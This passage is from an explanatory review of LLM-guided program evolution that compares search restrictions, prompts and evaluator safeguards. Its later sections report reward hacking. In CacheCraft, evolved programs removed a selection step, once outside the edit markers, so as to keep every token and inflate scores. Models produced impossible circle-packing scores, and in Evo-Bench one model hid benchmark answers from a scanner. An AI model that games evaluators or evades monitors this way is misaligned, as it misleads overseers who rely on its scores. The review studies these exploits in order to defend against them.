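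In the circle-packing problem, capping each radius at 0.1 limits the sum of the 26 radii to 2.6, so no search could have reached the usual 2.636. It is more interesting that all three methods found the same 2.514, which suggests that this is the best packing under the new rule, or at least one that is hard to improve.

For the second autocorrelation inequality, the restriction hurt the better search more. ShinkaEvolve fell from 0.896 to 0.868, while random sampling fell only from 0.874 to 0.867. Random sampling had not come close to the best known result even without the restriction, so it lost little when that result became unavailable. A restriction that lowers the best achievable result matters mainly for searches that are good enough, or run long enough, to reach the new limit.

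Some searches fell short of the best result they could have reached. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the three methods found arrangements of only 402 to 438 spheres, although mathematicians already knew of one with 592 and AlphaEvolve had found one with 593. The evaluator would have accepted either of these larger arrangements. Gideoni and colleagues point out that models often try to build an answer from scratch instead of extending a known one. On this problem, a better starting point would have helped far more than a larger solution space.

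### Hints can look like a better search

A prompt can improve a search without changing the program space or the solution space. To test this, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve six times on the circle-packing problem. Three runs used its usual prompt, which gives the best known result, suggests varying circle sizes and mixing patterns, and recommends a standard numerical optimiser. The other three used a prompt that describes little more than the task. All three runs with the expert hints found the best bound, compared with one of the three without them.

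Six runs are too few to measure the effect. If the hints made no difference, the four successes would still be distributed this way by chance one time in five. But the possibility that the hints helped casts doubt on comparisons in which each system has its own prompt. A designer who narrows a search usually also explains the restriction to the model, and the explanation may help as much as the restriction.

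Hints that work well for one method don't always suit another. The same expert prompt lowered the scores of both simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for random sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's designers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their own system tended to make.

Ready-made code was more useful to random sampling. In an earlier experiment, Gideoni and colleagues added a function to the prompt that calculates the best possible radii for any set of centres. After 1,000 samples, random sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing. The model only had to find good centres, much as FunSearch's model only had to score the options. But it could still ignore the function, which therefore provided the main benefit of a skeleton without ruling out any programs.

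### New structure or better numbers?

If free searches succeed mostly by adjusting numbers, a designer could fix the rest of the program and lose little. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gains in 121 runs of four open-source systems. The runs, each 100 steps long, covered six mathematical problems, ten programming-contest problems and five language models.

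A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types, and an edit could belong to several. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels agreed well with those of a human who had not seen the model's labels. The most common type was a change to a number, such as the speed at which an optimiser reduces its step size. Far fewer edits, about one in ten, replaced a central part of the algorithm with a different approach.

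The odds that these larger changes raised the score were 1.55 times those of other edits. If other edits helped 20% of the time, for example, replacing part of the algorithm would help about 28% of the time. Making the same calculation faster had an odds ratio of 1.61. Adding or removing a software library had the highest ratio, 3.58, but this type covered only 104 edits and was the one type on which the model and the human agreed poorly.

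Changing numbers also contributes to progress. Number changes were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score for their run as among all edits. They were also more common than usual in the chain of edits that led to each run's final program. About two-thirds of all edits had more than one label, so a new algorithm and a change to its settings often arrived together.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested the value of tuning more directly. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick up to eight numbers worth changing in each. A standard optimiser then tried 24 settings of these numbers while the rest of the program stayed fixed. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. They also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it.

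In the most striking case, the task was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The evolutionary search reached a score of 0.521 after 100 steps, but tuning a program from the middle of the same run gave 0.886. The later steps of the search used dozens of model calls and achieved less than tuning did with one model call and 24 evaluations.

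This does not show how much of the total gain came from structure and how much from tuning, and Pelleriti and colleagues give no such figures. A program from the middle of a run may already contain the important new ideas, so they would also need to tune the seed program to separate the two. Suppose the seed scores 1, tuning raises it to 1.5, and the full search reaches 2. Tuning alone could then account for at most half of the gain, and the rest would need some change to the program. Even then, the split would depend on the order of the changes, because a new algorithm may look useless until its settings are tuned.

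The traces also show that searches often leave their freedom unused. About 30% of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The form of the model's reply seems to matter. On one contest problem, 20% of the changed lines were old lines with new numbers when a DeepSeek model replied with edits to the existing program, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a study of rules for managing a language model's memory, likewise calls such evolution "a local refiner" and advises starting from a program whose structure is already good.

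A higher score in the search did not always mean a better program. When Pelleriti and colleagues checked 30 contest results on the organisers' private tests, nine did worse than the seed program even though their public scores had risen.

Conventional optimisers may be better than language models at tuning settings. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares them on the training settings of a small language model. With a fixed list of settings, the conventional methods consistently did better. Letting the language models edit the training code narrowed the gap, but conventional methods limited to the fixed list still did better, even against leading models of early 2026. Smaller language models needed the fixed list to have a chance of competing.

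### Ceilings, speed and cost

There is good evidence that restricting the solution space lowers the best achievable result, and weaker evidence that restricting the program space does. If an evaluator excludes the best answers, no search can return them, and the capped circles show how much worse the results can be. For programs, the best evidence is that RankEvolve's constrained version found nothing better in its last 85 steps while the freeform version kept improving, but each version was run only once. On the mathematical problems, tuning an existing program often did as well as further free search, so the structure reached halfway through a run did not limit those searches.

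None of these studies properly tests whether a restriction makes a search faster. Under the hit-rate condition, a narrow search should often lead at first and fall behind later. Checking this in RankEvolve would require the scores of all three versions at each step, over several runs. Nian and colleagues plot the scores at each step of one freeform run, but report only the best program from each of the other two versions. The extra gain from evolution in the ARC-AGI-2 DSL is consistent with a faster search, but Python did at least as well with the same number of model calls.

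The effect of freedom on a program's score depends on what the evaluator measures. The slow freeform search engine would have scored worse if the evaluator had penalized each millisecond, and the three versions might have ranked differently. Comparing their scores can therefore isolate the value of freedom only if every version's final program is allowed the same amount of computing.

RankEvolve's three seeds behave identically at the start, but their code differs in more than the freedom it allows, and the model reads that code before proposing a change. A seed that divides BM25 into named parts may give the model useful ideas as well as allow it to try them, so some of the difference between the versions could come from how people wrote the seeds.

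## Do scores and edit markers keep programs admissible?

RankEvolve's search engine became slower because the evaluator did not count speed. A search can also break a hard rule if the evaluator does not check for it, and its score may rise as a result. Designers usually rely on checks in the evaluator and on edit markers that keep the model from changing the code that enforces the rules. CacheCraft, a project that searched for policies to manage a language model's memory, used both. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes in detail how each failed.

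### Discarding part of a model's memory

When a language model processes a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for every token in a key-value cache and uses them to generate each new token. In one of the paper's examples, the cache for a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes up about 4 GB. Discarding three-quarters of the tokens cuts this to 1 GB, but the model can then no longer look up what those tokens contained, so a good rule discards tokens that the answer will not need.

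CacheCraft used OpenEvolve and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to search for such a rule. The rule runs once, after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has read the prompt and before it starts its answer. The evaluator measures Llama's score on RULER, a set of 13 tasks on long texts, such as finding a planted fact. Llama scores about 96 out of 100 with its whole cache.

Each candidate program contains two functions. The first gives every token a number for its importance, using any of 17 measurements, such as how much attention the model has paid to that token. The second returns the positions of the tokens to keep. It must return exactly as many positions as the budget allows, with no repeats and none outside the prompt. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens with 88% discarded, the budget is 491.

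The evaluator first checks that the code is valid and its imports work. It then runs the candidate on 2% of RULER, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, and drops it if it scores below 45. Survivors go on to a larger sample, which takes five to eight minutes. The final score is a quarter of the first result plus three-quarters of the second. In the longest run only about 12% of proposals survived, so by a rough calculation testing in stages saved two-thirds of the evaluation time.

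### The choice of starting program

In the first four searches, the rules discarded only 12% of the tokens, and the best score rose from 76.9 to 85.5. But when the researchers tested the last of these rules with 83% discarded, it scored about 40 points below hand-designed rules. The evaluator had measured the rule only at 12%, where the task was easy. The researchers ran the later searches at 83%.

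At that setting they compared several starting programs, one of which ranked tokens by a weighted sum of five measurements. The model could have used all 17 available measurements, but after 500 iterations the best program used only three of the original five, with new weights. It scored 73.4, well below ChunkKV, an existing hand-designed rule. The model did not use the richer measurements in four more runs with different settings either.

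The researchers then reduced the editable region to the formula that scores the tokens. They also made the richer measurements required inputs, so that the names of those inputs appeared in the code the model was editing. After these changes, a run of 500 iterations reached 90.14.

| Starting program | Best score with 83% discarded |
|---|---|
| Five measurements, both functions editable | 73.4 |
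| Richer measurements required, only the formula editable | 90.14 |
| Three measurements chosen from published research | 91.4 |
| ChunkKV (no search) | 85.1 |

Either change could explain the gain. A smaller region leaves the model less code to break, while the required inputs prompt it to use measurements it had left out. The second explanation seems more likely because the new program used one of those measurements, but only testing each change separately could show which one caused the gain.

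The 90.14 figure also comes from a single run. A later run with the same two changes reached 90.70 on the larger test sample, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The researchers had planned three such runs, but two stalled before saving any results.

Evolution contributed little to the best rule. The researchers chose its three measurements after studying published rules, and with their initial weights it scored about 91.2. The search adjusted the weights and raised the score by about 0.2. By contrast, a search that started from a single measurement, the size of each token's stored key, never passed the first test in 500 iterations.

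### Programs that discarded nothing

Two of the four extra runs from the five-measurement program scored 95.6. Llama scores 95.7 with its whole cache, so 95.6 was suspiciously high for programs that were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. The researchers counted the tokens and found that both programs had kept them all.

The selection function should sort the positions so that the most important tokens come last, then return only as many from the end of the list as the budget allows (491, for example). In both runs, an edit had removed the step that shortens the list, so the function returned every position. The evaluator used this list without checking its length.

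The edit may have begun as a slip, but it raised the score more than any honest improvement could. It also removed the pressure to find a better formula. If a program keeps every token, its importance scores have no effect on the result, so the search cannot distinguish a good formula from a bad one. The researchers restored the missing step and tested both programs again, with 88% discarded:

| Rule | Reported score | Corrected score |
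|---|---|---|
| Program from the first faulty run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Program from the second faulty run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| ChunkKV | 69.2 | – |
| CacheCraft's best rule | 84.6 | – |

The researchers noticed the problem because the scores matched a known ceiling. A less extreme violation would have been harder to spot. ChunkKV scores 94.7 when it keeps half the tokens, so a program that improperly kept half might have looked like a real discovery.

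### An edit outside the markers

With only the scoring formula editable, CacheCraft should have had the same kind of guarantee as Borg. If fixed code always keeps the 491 highest-scoring tokens, no formula can exceed the budget. The researchers placed the selection function outside the edit markers and explained the markers' purpose in a comment. They then started a 1,500-iteration run.

By iteration 1,073, the search had found a formula that used the same three measurements as CacheCraft's best rule, with different weights. At iteration 1,264, a new program became the best so far, scoring 96.06 on the first test and 95.61 on the second. The model had rewritten the selection function, which was outside the edit markers, and removed the same step as before. Another edit in that run had cut a data structure outside the markers from 22 fields to five.

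OpenEvolve did not enforce the edit markers. It applied the model's edits even when they replaced text outside the editable region, and its default prompt asked for improvements to the program without mentioning the markers.

The evaluator was also flawed because it did not enforce the number of positions that the written rules for this run already required. The researchers discarded the later result and reported the program from iteration 1,073 instead.

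### What each repair would have caught

The researchers propose three repairs: reject any edit outside the markers, state this rule in the prompt, and have the evaluator check for outputs of the wrong length or outputs that keep everything. They estimate the first repair needs about ten lines of code. The table shows which of the three errors each repair would have stopped.

| Repair | Selection step removed inside the region | Selection step removed outside the region | Data structure cut outside the region |
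|---|---|---|---|
| Reject outside edits | No | Yes | Yes |
| State the rule in the prompt | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Check the number of tokens kept | Yes | Yes | No |

The output check matters most of the three for the budget because it works wherever the edit was made. Enforcing the markers protects everything else in the skeleton, including rules that nobody thought to check. The prompt only makes outside edits less likely. The researchers expect stronger reasoning models to follow an unenforced rule more often, but they did not test this.

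A filter that rejects edits outside the editable region has to check all the text an edit would replace, since an edit can begin inside the region and run past the end marker. It also has to reject replacements that contain new markers, which could enlarge the region for later edits. A simpler method is to paste only the editable region of the model's program into a clean copy of the skeleton. This also works when the model rewrites the whole file.

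Some rules, including ChunkKV, keep or discard tokens in blocks of 20, so they cannot always meet the budget exactly. The output check in CacheCraft's evaluator therefore does not require an exact count from them. If the search can edit the code that chooses the blocks, this exception could let a program keep too many tokens. An upper limit of the budget plus one block would allow for rounding and still catch such a program.

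*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* refers to an issue report and two proposed code changes in OpenEvolve's public repository, but describes the gap as still present in version 0.5.1, which the project used. Anyone with a later version can check for the gap by submitting an edit to a line outside the markers and seeing whether the line changes.

### Fixed code in AlphaEvolve and RadonBench

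*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaEvolve, states that the system cannot modify the evaluation function. Customers run the evaluator on their own computers, so they can also check that the skeleton is unchanged. Before each evaluation, a script can remove the editable region from the candidate and compare the remaining text with the corresponding text in the seed program.

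But a candidate can change what fixed code does without changing its text. One mathematician in the study described a candidate that defined a new type of list with its own meaning of "length". If an evaluator checks the length of such a list, the candidate's code determines the result. The same trick could defeat the length check that CacheCraft needed. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting only plain data, such as numbers in a file, and counting them itself.

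*RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) protects its evaluator with fixed code and a full check of every answer. Its problem concerns splitting a set of points with whole-number coordinates into two groups so that the shapes spanned by the groups share a whole-number point. Pairing the opposite corners of a square with side 2 and a corner at (0, 0) gives such a split, because the diagonals cross at (1, 1). The corners of a square with side 1 have no such split, because its diagonals cross at (½, ½). Nobody knows whether 11 points in three dimensions, or 21 in four, can avoid every such split.

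One of the five methods that Xu and colleagues tried was program evolution with OpenEvolve. The model may change only four functions that build sets of points. Fixed code gives each program 16 known sets that are one point short of the target, allows it up to 1,000 calls to the checker, and accepts at most 32 sets in return. When the program has finished, the evaluator recalculates everything from the coordinates. It confirms that there are enough points, that they are distinct and have whole-number coordinates, and that none lies within the shape formed by the others. It then counts the whole-number points, k, at which some split fails. The score is

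0.50 + 0.49 / (1 + k) if k is at least 1, and 1 if k = 0

A near miss with k = 1 gets a partial score of 0.745, and only a solution can score 1. The best programs reached k = 1 in both three and four dimensions, but none of the five methods found a solution.

The recalculation matters more here than the limit on edits. An edit that removed the cap on checker calls would give a program extra computing time, but a bad set of points still could not pass as a solution unless the program could alter the evaluator. CacheCraft discovers an algorithm rather than an object, so it also needs fixed selection code.

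### What mathematicians using AlphaEvolve encountered

The mathematician with the unusual list was one of 11 who used AlphaEvolve for three months on their own research problems. Together they set up more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers interviewed them and studied their messages and system logs. Reward hacking was frequent, much as Georgiev and colleagues had found in their 67 problems. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

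The interface had two defences that applied before a search began. Users could run the seed program and evaluator in a sandbox and look at the resulting scores and pictures. A language model, the "critique agent", also compared the experiment with a list of known loopholes. The researchers report that the agent was effective at finding common loopholes, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. This is unsurprising, since the list came from problems that AlphaEvolve's team had already seen.

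After that, the mathematicians had to catch the exploits themselves. They looked at pictures of the constructions, checked whether gains were larger than rounding errors, and added scores that counted violations. They often ran a short experiment, corrected the evaluator, and started again before committing to a run of several days.

The study does not count the exploits, so it is unclear how often they occurred or how often the critique agent caught them. The researchers, some of whom helped to build AlphaEvolve, acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools are effective. The participants also had no strict limits on computing, so a team that pays for each run might restart less often and miss more exploits.

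One conversation in the study shows how a score can guide a search without relaxing a strict requirement. A participant wanted to slice every edge in a set with as few flat cuts as possible. The search made little progress because partial solutions earned no credit for coming close. The participant considered rewarding arrangements that slice most of the edges, but pointed out that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing 100%. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

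The penalty for each missed edge must be greater than 1 to guarantee that the solution with the lowest score is complete. Suppose the score is the number of cuts plus λ for each missed edge, and lower is better. If λ = 0.1, five cuts that miss three edges score 5.3, which beats a complete solution with six cuts. If λ is greater than 1, adding one cut for each missed edge always improves the score, because c cuts that miss m edges score c + λm, while the resulting complete solution scores c + m. Even then, the search may stop before it finds a complete solution.

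### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Exploits are harder to prevent when the model can use the web and a command line, and can read the answers to its test tasks. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models this access. Each model had to improve the software around a second, fixed model that answered research questions and did office work, among other tasks. The improving model received scores on 160 practice tasks for up to 20 rounds. Huang and colleagues then froze the improved software and tested it on 448 other tasks.

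They describe three kinds of reward hacking and a safeguard against each. The first is to pass protected information to the model that does the tasks, or to interfere with the scoring. The improving model can write only to its own software and a scratch folder. The scoring code, task lists and round count stay on the host computer, outside the improving model's sandbox. The model that does the tasks gets a read-only copy of the software and a version of each task without the answer. Even if the improving model copied practice answers into its software, those answers would help little on the 448 new tasks.

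The second kind is searching the web for the benchmark's answers. Huang and colleagues could not block the web because many of the tasks require it, so they scan the text that web and command-line tools return for signs of benchmark data or answer keys. If they confirm that such text reached the model, they set the score for that attempt to zero. They do not penalize a failed search for the answers.

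The third kind is hiding the retrieved material from the scanner, for example by encoding or rewording it. To catch this, Huang and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read the complete record of every run. It found evasion by one of the nine models, MiniMax M3. They set the affected scores to zero, and the corrected total put the model fifth.

The Codex audit found something that the pattern scan had missed, which is good evidence that it was worth doing. It doesn't show that the other eight models did nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues give no error rate for the audit, and it would not detect a model that hid its actions well enough. Keeping the scorer on the host computer is a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on recognising bad behaviour. As long as the sandbox works, the improving model cannot change the scorer.

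### A second model as inspector

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, use a language model to inspect candidates during the search. In their system, Vesper, a coding agent writes each candidate and the evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The search does not use flagged candidates as parents.

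Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles, using the same number of tokens for every run. Two models took turns writing candidates, with and without access to a database of earlier attempts. The cheaper model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini, was always the inspector. The table shows candidate counts and flag rates averaged over two runs, and the best score from either run. After the searches without inspection, they removed every score above 3.

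| Model writing the candidates | Database | Candidates inspected | Flagged | Best score with inspection | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The percentages show how often the inspector flagged a program, not how often it was right. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many legitimate programs it flagged or how many exploits it missed. The count in the second row is also uncertain, because their text gives 29 of 352 candidates (8.2%) and their table gives 26 of 338.

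They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The inspector could have been worse at recognising exploits written by its own model, but the runs without inspection also support their conclusion. In those runs, GPT-5.2-codex produced scores above 10 billion, while the smaller model never produced an impossible score. The comparison still covers only two models on one problem.

The inspector caught the most blatant exploits, since no impossible score survived in any inspected run. But inspection did not lead to a better packing in any row of the table. It also used part of the token budget, so GPT-5.2-codex produced about a quarter fewer candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of a search almost meaningless. Yet the uninspected searches reached 2.63599, slightly above AlphaEvolve's result, although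 they may have found that packing before the exploits took over.

A simple calculation would have removed the impossible scores at no cost. The circles have a total area of at most 1, so

(r₁ + … + r₂₆)² ≤ 26(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 26/π

and no valid packing can score more than about 2.88. An exact check of walls and overlaps, run where the agent cannot reach it, would also reject invalid packings with believable scores. In Vesper, the starting files include the evaluation code, and agents can edit freely within their workspace. If the system scores candidates with that copy, moving it out of the agents' reach would be a better repair than inspecting the results.

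Inspection and exact checking can also differ on what counts as a violation. Ishibashi and colleagues list hard-coded answers among the exploits to detect. But if a program contains only the 78 numbers of a valid new packing, that packing is still a discovery, and an inspector that rejected the program would discard a good result.

Even an accurate inspector may not be accurate enough for a search. Suppose 80 of 1,000 candidates are exploits, and the inspector catches each with 90% probability, independently of the others. It would miss eight on average, and the chance of catching all 80 is about 1 in 4,600. With a 99% catch rate, it would still miss at least one exploit 55% of the time. Because a search selects for high scores, a single missed exploit can rank first and become the parent of many other candidates.

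Real errors would not be independent, which could make matters better or worse. An inspector that recognises one kind of exploit will probably catch most copies of it, but it may miss every copy of a kind it does not recognise. The search discards the exploits that the inspector flags, so those that remain are the ones it tends to miss. The inspector also reads the candidate's comments and variable names, which could mislead it.

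Circle packing would be a good problem for measuring these errors, because an exact checker can determine which packings are valid. Ishibashi and colleagues could run such a checker on every packing, flagged or not, and count how often the inspector was wrong. The result might not apply to problems without an exact checker, where an inspector would be most useful.

An inspector can also find rules that are missing from the evaluator. If one had noticed that a CacheCraft program returned every position, the researchers could have added a length check straight away. That check would have applied to every later candidate, so no model would have had to spot the same error again.
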